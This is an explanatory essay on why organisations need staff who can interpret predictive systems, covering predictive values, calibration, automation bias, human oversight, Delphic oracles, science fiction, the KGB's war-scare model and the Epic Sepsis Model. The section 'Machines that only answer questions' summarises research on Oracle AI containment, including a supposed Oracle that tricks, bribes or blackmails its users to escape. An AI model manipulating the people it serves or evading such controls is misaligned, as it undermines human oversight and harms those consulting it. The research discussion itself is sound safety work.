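# Operator training and the risk of running predictive systems with staff who cannot interpret them

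## What a predictive system tells its operator and what interpreting it takes

A predictive system is software that outputs a score, class, forecast or recommendation about a case whose true state nobody yet knows. Hospitals use such systems to pick out scans that may show bleeding, police forces use them to estimate how likely a suspect is to offend again, and employment services use them to decide how much help a job seeker should get. The operator is the member of staff who acts on the output, such as a radiologist, custody officer, caseworker or judge. The deploying organisation puts the system to use and chooses its operators, as distinct from the developer that built it.

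An organisation can buy a good predictive system and still have nobody on shift who can interpret its output. To interpret an output, an operator has to know what it means, how reliable it is for the case at hand, and what action it can justify. Much of the information needed for this is lost before the output reaches the screen.

### From a scan to a decision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for overseeing AI systems, uses the example of a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute haemorrhage, or fresh bleeding. The tool highlights suspect regions and computes a probability of haemorrhage for each scan. Radiologists or emergency clinicians review the flags, look at the images and decide quickly what to do.

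Most of what a doctor could learn about a patient never reaches the predictive system. A scan does not show how she fell, what medicines she takes or whether her speech has worsened in the last hour. The developer has fitted a model to earlier scans with known diagnoses, and the model applies patterns from those scans to turn the new one into a number. That number does not show whether any of the earlier scans resembled hers. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes how a usually reliable system, given an input unlike its training data, can produce a confident but wrong prediction of low risk instead of failing safely.

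A score of 0.8 doesn't show the reasons behind it or how well supported it is. It looks the same whether it rests on thousands of similar scans or a handful. The system raises a flag when the score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, scans scoring 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same flag, and scans scoring 0.49 and 0.01 produce none. Whoever set the threshold also decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed bleed, and the operator may never learn what they chose.

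A risk label can hide both prediction errors and differences between patients. The D-PACE score adds up points to sort people who have received a new aortic valve through a catheter into low, intermediate and high risk of a later fault in the heart's electrical conduction. *External validation of the D-PACE score for predicting late high-grade atrioventricular block* compares predictions with outcomes for 141 patients in Colombia. In the intermediate band, the average prediction was 18.9 percent and the observed rate was 8.8 percent, though only three of 34 patients had events, so chance may explain part of the gap. In the low band, the predicted and observed rates were almost equal, at 5.8 and 5.9 percent. But all of those events occurred in patients who had a new valve inside an older artificial one, which a doctor who sees only the word "low" would not know.

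A hospital might show the flag as a red banner, or only by moving the scan up the reading queue, and neither shows the threshold or the tool's record at that hospital. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that even a display's colours can make an operator more likely to accept an output hastily. A missing flag is even harder to interpret, because it may mean a low score, a score just short of the threshold, or a scan that never reached the software.

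Finally, the operator, here a doctor, decides whether to treat the patient, scan again or send the patient home. The file may then show that the tool raised a flag and the doctor ordered treatment, but not whether the doctor agreed with the flag or merely went along with it.

### The numbers behind a flag

Four counts describe how a flagging system has performed on cases whose true state later became known.

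| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | a | b |
| Not flagged | c | d |

*Is "no test is better than a bad test"?*, a study of mass testing for COVID-19, derives sensitivity and specificity from a table of this kind, and the other two quantities follow from the same counts:

- Sensitivity = a / (a + c). Of the cases that have the condition, the share that the system flags.
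- Specificity = d / (b + d). Of the cases without the condition, the share that the system leaves alone.
- Base rate = (a + c) / (a + b + c + d). The share of all cases that have the condition. Medical writers call it prevalence.
- Positive predictive value (PPV) = a / (a + b). Of the flagged cases, the share that have the condition.

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated from people whose condition is known. An operator has only a flag and must judge how likely the condition is, which requires the PPV. These measures are easy to confuse. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that comes out positive in about 86 percent of men who have the disease. This does not mean that a man with a positive result almost certainly has cancer, because the figure leaves out all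 the healthy men who also test positive.

*Optimization of Case Definitions for Sensitivity as a Preventive Strategy* sets out the formula that connects the quantities:

PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

When the condition is rare, the second term in the denominator, which stands for the false alarms, can be much larger than the first, even if sensitivity is perfect. Alerts from the same software may therefore deserve a prompt response in a trauma centre but a less urgent one in a clinic that scans everybody with a headache. A later section covers the arithmetic and how people interpret it. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* notes that a test's sensitivity and specificity are reliably known, whereas the base rate is often highly uncertain. The figure an operator most needs thus depends on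 the one the organisation may know least about. Sensitivity and specificity are also only roughly stable, and *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* notes that study design and the make-up of the population can shift both.

Moving the threshold trades sensitivity against specificity. The same article cites a diagnostic cut-off with a sensitivity of 98 percent and a specificity of 16 percent. This cut-off misses 2 in every 100 people who have the condition and flags 84 in every 100 who do not. Whether that is sensible depends on what happens after someone is flagged.

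Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* writes it as P[Y = 1 | S = r] = r, meaning that the event happens in a share r of cases with score r. *Survival Models for Predictive Maintenance and Remaining Useful Life* gives the example of a model that assigns each of 100 assets a 20 percent chance of failing within a month. If the model is well calibrated, about 20 should fail.

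A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a review of risk models in heart surgery, stresses that these properties are independent and that researchers often leave calibration out when they report on machine-learning models. *Perioperative risk scores* points out that a model with good calibration on average can still give wrong risks for certain subgroups. In the D-PACE figures, for example, the average prediction and the observed rate across all 141 patients both work out at about 22 percent, but the prediction for the intermediate band was double the observed rate.

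### Claim, reliability, action

Three members of staff who see the scan with the score of 0.8 might each know something different about it. A junior doctor knows that about 80 of every 100 scans with this score should show a bleed, but she doesn't know that the hospital replaced its scanner last month and that nobody has checked the tool since. The radiographer knows about the scanner and rightly distrusts the score, but he believes that 0.8 measures the size of the bleed. The duty manager doesn't know what the score means or that the scanner was replaced, but she knows that under the hospital's protocol a flag moves a scan to the front of the queue and cannot by itself send anyone to surgery.

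Each has something the others need. The duty manager has to do more than look up the rule, because a prediction seldom settles what to do. In 2017 Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool called HART that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. The EDPS cites observers who found that the scores guided decisions on whether to charge a suspect or release him to a rehabilitation programme. Even an accurate forecast that a man is likely to reoffend does not show that the programme would make him less likely to, because showing that requires evidence about the programme.

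### Knowledge of the subject, knowledge of the tool, authority

Interpreting a prediction takes knowledge of the subject, such as medicine, welfare law or policing, and knowledge of the tool, and often no one person has both. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that hospitals have to maintain their pathologists' skill in reading tissue even as software takes on more of the volume, because nobody can oversee the software without that skill. Gaube and colleagues describe knowledge of the tool as understanding how the model behaves and how it goes wrong. A lawyer who knows every rule of a benefit may not know that a fraud flag is wrong four times in five, while an analyst who knows the error rate may not see that a particular claimant is exempt.

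In the Basque Country, police and later judges have used a scale called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. They presumably knew the law and their work. But according to the EDPS, they reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, were unsure how to use them in a decision, and in some instances followed them without scrutiny.

An operator's authority to act is separate from having information and interpreting it correctly. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service ran an algorithm that placed job seekers in one of three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they also had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to use that power. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above. An adviser in one of those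 offices could know that a client's category was wrong and still leave it unchanged, and more training would not have helped her. Gaube and colleagues make the same distinction. They treat having, noticing and correctly interpreting information as part of monitoring, and permission, skill and willingness to act as part of intervention.

In a footnote, the EDPS defines an operator as someone with proper training and enough authority to override the system. This is a fair account of what the job requires, but it would exclude many of the operators in the paper's own examples, who had neither the training nor the authority.

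### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for what operators do with automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished four terms, three of which describe operators' behavior. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, which they say is commonly caused by false alarms, often because nobody considered the base rate when setting the trade-off between false alarms and omissions. For a predictive system, disuse means ignoring or discounting an output that would have improved the decision.

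Abuse differs from misuse and disuse because designers and managers commit it, not the operator. They do so when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, leaving the operator with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. Abuse can in turn promote both misuse and disuse. Investigators who find a caseworker accepting a system's flags without checking them have found misuse, but they should also ask who designed the caseworker's job.

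The tendency behind misuse is usually called automation bias, which means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes two forms: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it, and commission errors, in which people follow an automated directive without checking it against other information or despite contrary signs. A doctor makes an omission error by sending home a patient with a bleed because no flag appeared, and a commission error by treating a flagged bleed that the image plainly does not show.

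Definitions of automation bias differ on whether operators see the information that contradicts the system. The formal definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people stop looking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* speaks of users who discount contradictory information, which implies that they have seen it. Skitka treated this as an open question and designed experiments to separate the two accounts. The answer matters for training because a reminder to check other sources may help operators who never look at them, but it does little for those who look and then believe the machine.

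The alternative to misuse and disuse is appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition under which reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will do well on average but fail this test. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that overreliance is typically unintentional, so asking operators whether they defer too much is unlikely to reveal it.

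Two measures help to distinguish performance from compliance. The override rate is the share of outputs that operators change or reject, and the error-detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that they recognise as wrong. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases, an override rate of about 5 percent. The EDPS remarks that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgement was. The override rate alone cannot show how well officers judge the outputs, because officers who reject one output in twenty at random could have the same rate as officers who reject every wrong output and no others.

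### The person added for safety

Many deployments are based on the argument that software fails on unusual cases and people handle them well, so a person who reviews the output and can reject it will make the system safe. This review is called human oversight, whether it happens before or after the output takes effect.

The EDPS holds that the mere presence of a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. It disputes twelve assumptions behind the opposite view, including that automation leaves human judgement unchanged, that operators know what to do, and that they have the authority to decide. If an operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it, the decision is in effect automated, whoever signs it. The paper draws on work by Sterz and colleagues for four conditions that effective oversight must meet, none of which follows automatically from hiring a reviewer: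 a means of intervening, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role.

An organisation that counts on people to catch errors also has less reason to test the software, and may use the reviewer as an excuse for putting a defective system into service. The paper also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She called this task impossible, which seems too strong for many predictive systems. A doctor who has examined the patient has evidence that is not in the scan, and can catch some errors without repeating the model's calculation. Bainbridge's objection is strongest where the operator has only the information the software had.

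The evidence in the EDPS paper is limited because it supports each assumption's failure with an illustrative case or study, which shows that the assumption can fail but not how often it does. Some of the cases, such as the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona, also concern machines that steer rather than systems that advise. The paper treats oversight as one of several safeguards and does not recommend removing people. It proposes that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deploying organisation should presume that the decisions are automated and build its oversight accordingly.

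## Oracles and their interpreters in history and fiction

People were interpreting predictions long before software existed. Greek cities sent delegates to Delphi to question the Pythia, a priestess who spoke for the god Apollo. Citizens at home then had to work out what her answer meant and what to do about it. Storytellers from Herodotus to Isaac Asimov have described what happens when the interpreter is missing, mistaken or powerless. Their stories do not show how often such failures occur, since authors can invent disasters. But they help distinguish the causes of failure, because each story lacks a different skill or member of staff.

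### Delphi

In the *Timaeus*, Plato says that a person receives a revelation in an irrational state, such as sleep or possession, and cannot judge it while the state lasts, so others who are in their right minds must interpret it. *General Introduction* (Peradotto, 2022) summarises a reading of Plato by the classicist Claude Calame, in which the revelation is raw material that makes sense only to someone who reasons about it. Calame regards this reasoning as a practical skill, and points out that Homer classes seers as craftsmen, alongside healers and carpenters.

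Herodotus writes that Croesus, king of Lydia, tested several oracles before asking whether to attack Persia. His messengers asked each one what the king was doing on a particular day, and Delphi correctly answered that he was boiling a tortoise and a lamb in a bronze pot. When he then asked about the war, the Pythia replied that if he attacked he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and lost, and the empire he destroyed was his own. When he complained, the Pythia told him that he should have sent again to ask whose empire the god meant.

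Croesus tested the oracle more thoroughly than many buyers test software. But his test question had an unambiguous answer, and he took the result as a reason to trust a later answer that had two possible readings. Nobody at his court was responsible for pointing out the other reading.

The Athenians did better when the Persians invaded Greece in 480 BC. The Pythia had told them that a wooden wall would keep them safe. Some thought she meant the fence around the Acropolis, and others thought she meant the fleet. The professional interpreters expected a defeat at sea. Themistocles, a politician who had pressed for a larger navy, argued from the wording that the enemy would be the ones to die. The citizens accepted his reading and won at Salamis. Calame sees in this episode a city whose politics let ordinary citizens interpret oracles. It's hard to tell whether Themistocles was the better interpreter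 or just wanted a sea battle, but the Athenians at least compared several readings before they acted.

Scholars doubt that the Pythia said many of these things. Kindt explains in *Revisiting Delphi* that the ancient evidence stops once the enquirer enters the temple. In 1978 the classicist Joseph Fontenrose compared when each answer was supposedly given with when an author first recorded it. Answers that authors recorded soon afterwards were often plain statements about the past or present. The famous ambiguous predictions mostly appear in accounts of events from long before the author's lifetime. Herodotus, for example, wrote about a century after Croesus fell. Another classicist, Maurizio Giangiulio, argues that communities composed such predictions as part of the stories they told about themselves.

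Scholars also disagree about whether priests reworded the answers, and too little evidence survives to settle the matter. Some have supposed that priests turned the Pythia's babble into intelligible answers. Gregory Nagy argues instead that the *prophētēs*, or spokesman, put her words into verse or made them clearer without controlling their content, and that cities later reshaped the answers to suit their politics. If priests did reword the answers, enquirers would have depended on an interpretation they couldn't see or check, whereas on Nagy's account they received the original output and had to do all the interpreting themselves.

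Kindt finds that in Delphic stories, with a single notable exception, the prediction always comes true in the end. This should make a modern reader wary, because when things went badly, believers could say that the client had failed to consult the oracle, disobeyed it or misunderstood it. People who explain every failure this way can never discover that the oracle was wrong. Similarly, an organisation that blames every bad outcome on operator error may never discover that its software was wrong.

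### Three machines in fiction

Sheckley's *Ask a Foolish Question* (1953) describes a machine called Answerer that knows everything but can answer only valid questions. Its builders made it for less sophisticated races and then left it alone on a planet. A visitor whose people gather a substance called purple asks what their work is for. Two human scientists ask what life is, what death is and whether the universe is expanding. Answerer cannot reply to any of them, because every question rests on a false assumption. Lingman, the older scientist, likens this to being asked why someone was born under Scorpio, which he couldn't answer in terms of the zodiac because the zodiac has nothing to do with it. The story ends with the remark that "in order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer."

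The visitors lack knowledge of the subject, and nobody at the site can help them turn a bad question into a good one. The builders are partly to blame. Answerer reflects that they should have let it try to untangle muddled questions. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms this is abuse, because the designers left people with a task they could not do. Still, Answerer is safer than many real systems in one respect, because it refuses bad questions. A tool that predicts reoffending, for example, will return a score even if the officer needs to know something else.

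The Oracle, the machine in *Perfect Answer* (Stecher, 1958), has the opposite design. It answers almost any question from anyone who walks in, in terms the questioner can understand. Two explorers, Bates and Farnum, find it on a planet whose people ask it about everything from building translation devices to avoiding hangovers. When Bates asks how they know it tells the truth, the explorers' guide replies that the Oracle told them so. The enormous building around the machine once housed scholars but is now empty, because people saw no sense in learning what the Oracle already knew.

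The Oracle's makers, a distant race alarmed by the spread of human beings, designed it as a weapon. It gives accurate answers so that people who have it stop learning for themselves, and an audit of those answers would find nothing wrong. The planet has lost the staff who could check the machine, notice the decline or manage without it. Bates wants to make the Oracle answer only him, but his use of it would be as unsupervised as the public's.

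Farnum understands the danger and shoots Bates to stop him, then realises that their ship needs two trained people to fly it. Stecher ends the story with Farnum walking back to the Oracle, promising himself that he will ask only one question. Knowing the risk doesn't protect him, because he is short of staff and has no other way to get home.

Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War" (1961) is about an organisation that has filled all the right posts. Earth and its allies have just defeated an enemy civilisation, and a vast computer named Multivac is credited with the victory. *A Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (Tearle, 2023) lists the three characters: John Henderson, Multivac's Chief Programmer; Max Jablonsky, its Chief Interpreter; and Lamar Swift, Executive Director of the Solar Federation.

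In Isaac Asimov's "The Machine That Won the War", Henderson didn't trust the data he received, so he altered them before they went into the computer, Multivac. Jablonsky was short of competent staff and reliable parts, and knew that Multivac was not working properly. Literariness' *Analysis of Isaac Asimov's The Machine That Won the War* (2021) recounts that Jablonsky used his intuition to correct the results. Neither man told the other during the war. Swift did not trust what reached him either. Freedman (2024), in *Dystopian Visions*, quotes the closing scene, in which Swift takes a coin from his pocket and reveals that he tossed it whenever he faced a hard decision.

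Hidden corrections can add up to a new error even when each is sensible. Suppose commanders overstate enemy losses by a quarter, so that they report 100 destroyed ships as 125. If Henderson cuts the figure by a fifth, it returns to 100. If Jablonsky then suspects the same exaggeration and cuts the result by another fifth, Swift sees 80. Freedman says he also leaves room for the user's judgement when he builds spreadsheets. That is reasonable if colleagues can see the adjustment and its size, which Jablonsky's colleagues could not.

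If Multivac advised Swift either to attack or to wait, he would have overridden it about half the time by tossing a coin. An auditor might have mistaken this for unusually independent judgment. The victory was no better as evidence of how he made decisions, since people credited it to Multivac, whose advice he had ignored.

### The KGB's computer model

In the early 1980s, Soviet intelligence officers were in a position similar to Henderson's. *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997) describes how their services went on alert in 1981 to watch for American preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, and began a collection programme known as RYAN, or RYaN. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the episode in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), which the National Security Archive (2015) published after a 12-year fight for its release.

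According to the Board, the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s to track the balance of power between the Soviet Union and the United States, and began running it in 1979. Its database held 40,000 weighted items, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, reportedly received results monthly.

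The model expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 100 | Combined economic, military and political power of the United States |
| 70 | Soviet power with a desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Soviet Union safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | Soviet power as the model calculated it by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

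A score of 45 was an estimate of relative strength. KGB analysts treated it as a warning of war only because they assumed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. No country had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack, so the analysts had no past cases for checking the thresholds of 60 and 40. The model may have been right about Soviet weakness, but that would not have been evidence of what the Americans intended. Similar American simulations suggested that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives.

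The Board suspects that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it expressed a confusing situation as a number and almost all of them had trained as engineers. The Board also says the model's influence on the Politburo is unclear, and found no evidence of contingency plans based on the scores.

The programme also relied on officers abroad. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, ordered a special institute to draw up instructions for them quickly, and some officers thought the haste made the instructions worse. The list of things to watch included movements of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings. In February 1983 Moscow told KGB stations in NATO countries to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

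None of the political officers working on the programme in the London station believed that an attack was imminent, and two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. The station still kept sending alarmist reports to meet the demand for them. CrimeReads' *Oleg Gordievsky*, a profile of a KGB officer who secretly worked for British intelligence, blames Andropov, whose officers found evidence of a coming attack because he was convinced they would.

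These officers knew their subject and judged the evidence sensibly, so more training in either would not have helped. They needed a way to record their disbelief and superiors who wanted to hear it. Anyone in Moscow who read the reports without knowing about these doubts would have overestimated the danger. The Board describes the programme in general terms as an effort to collect data for computer analysis, but does not trace London's reports into the model, so its account does not show whether they changed the score. The wider history is also uncertain. The Board relied partly on defectors, and the National Security Archive notes vehement disagreement among policymakers and historians about the war scare.

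The Board mainly criticised American analysts, who declared in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict, while admitting that they had inadequate information about what those leaders thought. A few months earlier, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer 83, Soviet forces had taken steps previously seen only in real crises. The American officers in charge did not respond with an alert of their own. The Board thinks they were right, but attributes their decision to instinct, because nobody had given them guidance on what such Soviet behaviour might mean.

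It recommended that analysts faced with ambiguous evidence list each plausible interpretation, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm wrongly rejecting it would do. An interpretation can then affect a decision even if it is probably wrong. Croesus might have thought it unlikely that the great empire was his own, but he had enough to lose that it was worth asking the oracle which empire it meant.

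### Machines that only answer questions

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building a powerful AI as an Oracle, a system that can only answer questions, in the hope that this would limit the harm it could do. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) argues that answers also affect the world, and that a sufficiently capable Oracle with goals of its own might trick, bribe or blackmail the people who consult it. The paper deliberately assumes an extremely intelligent machine that wants to escape, and acknowledges that nobody knows how easy it would be to manipulate people through answers alone.

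An answer can also change the outcome without any such motive. If an Oracle predicts that a share price will rise, investors may buy the shares and make the prediction true. Armstrong and O'Rourke's "counterfactual Oracle" avoids this by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits for the real outcome and scores the forecast automatically. They call this an erasure. The Oracle's reward is:

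R = I × S(F, o)

Here I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity to be predicted, and o is the Oracle's answer. The score S is highest on average when o equals the expected value of F. The Oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing them.

The result is easy to misread, as their experiment with 26 fictional companies shows. When nobody saw a forecast, the company's profit was unaffected. When people did see it, the profit became 70 percent of what it would otherwise have been plus 60 percent of the forecast. For a company that would have made 6, the correct counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. An operator who compared the two numbers might conclude that the Oracle was faulty, though it had correctly predicted the profit the company would have made if nobody had seen the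 forecast. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

Their other design, the "low-bandwidth Oracle", can choose only from a short list of answers that its users believe are safe, such as yes and no. Users do read these answers, so they have to avoid questions where naming an unlikely outcome could make it likely. An Oracle asked to pick next week's best-performing share might cause the rise it predicts.

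The counterfactual design also depends on its users. When an erasure hides an answer, they must not put the same question to a second Oracle. If the first Oracle could predict that they would, it would no longer be forecasting a world in which nobody had read an answer. An operator who faced a deadline and had never heard the reason for this rule would probably ask again.

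## How a risk score is misread

Operators misread even outputs that have only one meaning, often because they think a number measures something it doesn't.

### The same tool in two places

Suppose a tool with 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity screens 10,000 people for a condition that 2 percent of them have. It flags 160 of the 200 people who have the condition and misses the other 40. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,800 people without the condition, or 980. Of the 1,140 flags, 160 are right and about six in seven are wrong, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV) of 14 percent.

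Now suppose a specialist clinic uses the same tool on 10,000 patients, 20 percent of whom have the condition.

| | Base rate 2 percent | Base rate 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 200 | 2,000 |
| Rightly flagged | 160 | 1,600 |
| Missed | 40 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 980 | 800 |
| All flags | 1,140 | 2,400 |
| PPV | 14 percent | 67 percent |
| Unflagged people who have the condition | 0.5 percent | 5.3 percent |

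A nurse who has read that the tool catches 80 percent of cases may tell a flagged patient in the first group that he has an 80 percent chance of being ill, which overstates his risk almost sixfold. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* calls this error the inverse fallacy. A colleague who thinks 90 percent specificity means that one flag in ten is wrong makes a similar mistake, because the other 10 percent is the share of healthy people who are flagged, not the share of flags that are wrong.

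A doctor who moves from the specialist clinic to general screening can misread a risk score even if she understands the statistics. At the clinic, she learned from experience that two flags in three were right. Most flags in general screening are false, but she sees no sign of this on the screen because the software, the threshold and the red banner are the same.

Overall accuracy can also mislead a manager. At the lower base rate, the tool correctly classifies 8,980 of the 10,000 people, or about 90 percent, but a tool that never flagged anyone would correctly classify 98 percent.

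Operators can also overcorrect by dismissing flags as worthless once they learn that the PPV is 14 percent. A flagged person is still seven times as likely to have the condition as the average person screened, and about 31 times as likely as someone the tool did not flag. Testing seven people to find one case may well be worthwhile if the next step is a cheap blood test for a dangerous disease, but a 14 percent PPV does not justify an operation or an arrest.

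The Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, published a similar calculation for rapid COVID-19 tests with a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 98 percent. The share of positive results that were correct rose from 2 percent when 5 people in 10,000 were infected to almost 82 percent when 1,000 in 10,000 were infected.

### Percentages and counts of people

Professionals do badly at working out what a positive result means when the figures are given as percentages. In one well-known example, 1 percent of women in a screening programme have breast cancer, 80 percent of the women with cancer get a positive mammogram, and so do 9.6 percent of the women without it. *Explaining computation of predictive values* cites a study in which 95 of 100 physicians put the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer at 70 to 80 percent, when the correct figure is 7.8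 percent. The paper also cites research in which most of the AIDS counsellors studied assured low-risk clients that false positives never occur.

*Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* gives the same problem in counts. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have breast cancer, and 80 of these have a positive mammogram. Of the 9,900 without cancer, 950 also have a positive mammogram. The reader adds 80 and 950 and sees that 80 of the 1,030 women with positive mammograms have cancer.

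Psychologists call such figures natural frequencies, which *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* defines as counts that preserve the base rate. They shorten the calculation because a doctor needs only the numbers of true and false positives, whereas with percentages she has to combine the base rate, the sensitivity and the false-positive rate. Replacing percentages with counts is not enough if the counts leave out the base rate. A leaflet stating that the first tool above flags "80 of 100 people with the condition and 10 of 100 without it" omits that people without the condition are 49 times as numerous as those with it.

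The best-known evidence comes from Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, who gave 160 gynaecologists a mammography problem. When the problem used percentages, 21 percent of them found the right answer. According to *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 87 percent found it after the researchers trained them to translate percentages into natural frequencies. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports the same two figures only as results for the two formats. The difference matters to an organisation redesigning a screen, because the rise to 87 percent followed training as well as a change of format. When Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems in natural frequencies, almost half found the answer. The students were not gynaecologists, so the two results don't show how much the training added, but they suggest that a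 better display alone may leave many operators wrong.

There is good evidence that counts help. The systematic review *How well do health professionals interpret diagnostic information?* found five studies on the question, three of them randomised trials. In all five, people estimated more accurately with natural frequencies. Other researchers have repeated the result with judges and managers. Psychologists disagree about the reason. Some think people evolved to learn from counting events, so counts suit the way they think. Others think counts help because they show that the true positives are a subset of all the positives. Diagrams of the subsets and clearer wording also improve answers, which fits the second explanation well but doesn't rule out the first.

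The 2026 study of diagnostic reasoning shows that people can be confident in wrong answers. Thirty physicians and 56 students answered eight questions in percentages and rated their certainty from 0 to 4. On each question, between 65 and 93 percent of them were wrong. The researchers scored each answer by its certainty rating, positive if right and negative if wrong, so a fully confident mistake scored −4 and a hesitant one close to zero. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that was not statistically significant. Specialists and senior physicians averaged −0.15, compared with −1.24 for junior doctors.

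These comparisons are shaky because they involved 19 senior and 11 junior doctors, all from two hospitals. Four of the questions required almost exactly the right number, so a doctor with a roughly correct idea of the risk could fail them. The systematic review found little benefit from experience, and in one of the studies it covered, 29 percent of newly qualified doctors estimated accurately, compared with 15 percent of experienced ones. An organisation therefore shouldn't assume that senior staff will read a score correctly. It also shouldn't rely on operators to ask for help, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer has no reason to ask.

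Even a well-designed display of counts needs local data. If a hospital copies "160 of 1,140" from the developer's brochure but its own patients have a different base rate, the figure won't apply to those patients, even if staff understand it perfectly.

### A score taken for a probability

Many tools give each case a score from 0 to 100, and it's natural to read 37 as a 37 percent chance. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of the American company Epic Systems' hospital records software, produces such scores. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the company's description of the first version's output as "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which encourages this reading.

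*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the score at which the model would catch 60 percent of sepsis cases in each one.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that catches 60 percent of cases | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases with no usable score |
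|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9 percent | 14 | 13 percent | 30.1 percent |
| Oregon | 7.1 percent | 29 | 26 percent | 15.4 percent |
| Emory | 3.7 percent | 37 | 25 percent | 9.8 percent |
| MetroHealth | 2.2 percent | 35 | 20 percent | 20.0 percent |

At Emory, 25 of every 100 patients who scored above the cut-off of 37 developed sepsis during their stay. If the score were a patient's percentage chance of developing sepsis, at least 37 would have. At MetroHealth, the cut-off was 35, and 20 of every 100 patients above it developed sepsis. The two figures were closer at Michigan, where the cut-off was 14 and 13 of every 100 patients above it developed sepsis. Each system had adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the same score can mean different things in different places. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory and still treated a score of 20 as high would be using a cut-off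 that didn't fit Emory's version of the model.

The worked example kept sensitivity and specificity fixed while the base rate changed, but the table shows that specificity can also differ between hospitals. Sepsis was more common at Michigan than at Emory, so Michigan's PPV would have been higher if only the base rate had differed. Instead, it was about half as high as Emory's, because specificity was 83 percent at Michigan and 94 percent at Emory. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a similar pattern in earlier research, where the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. An operator therefore cannot rely on a PPV calculated from the published sensitivity and specificity and the local base rate, and someone has to measure the tool's performance where it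 is used.

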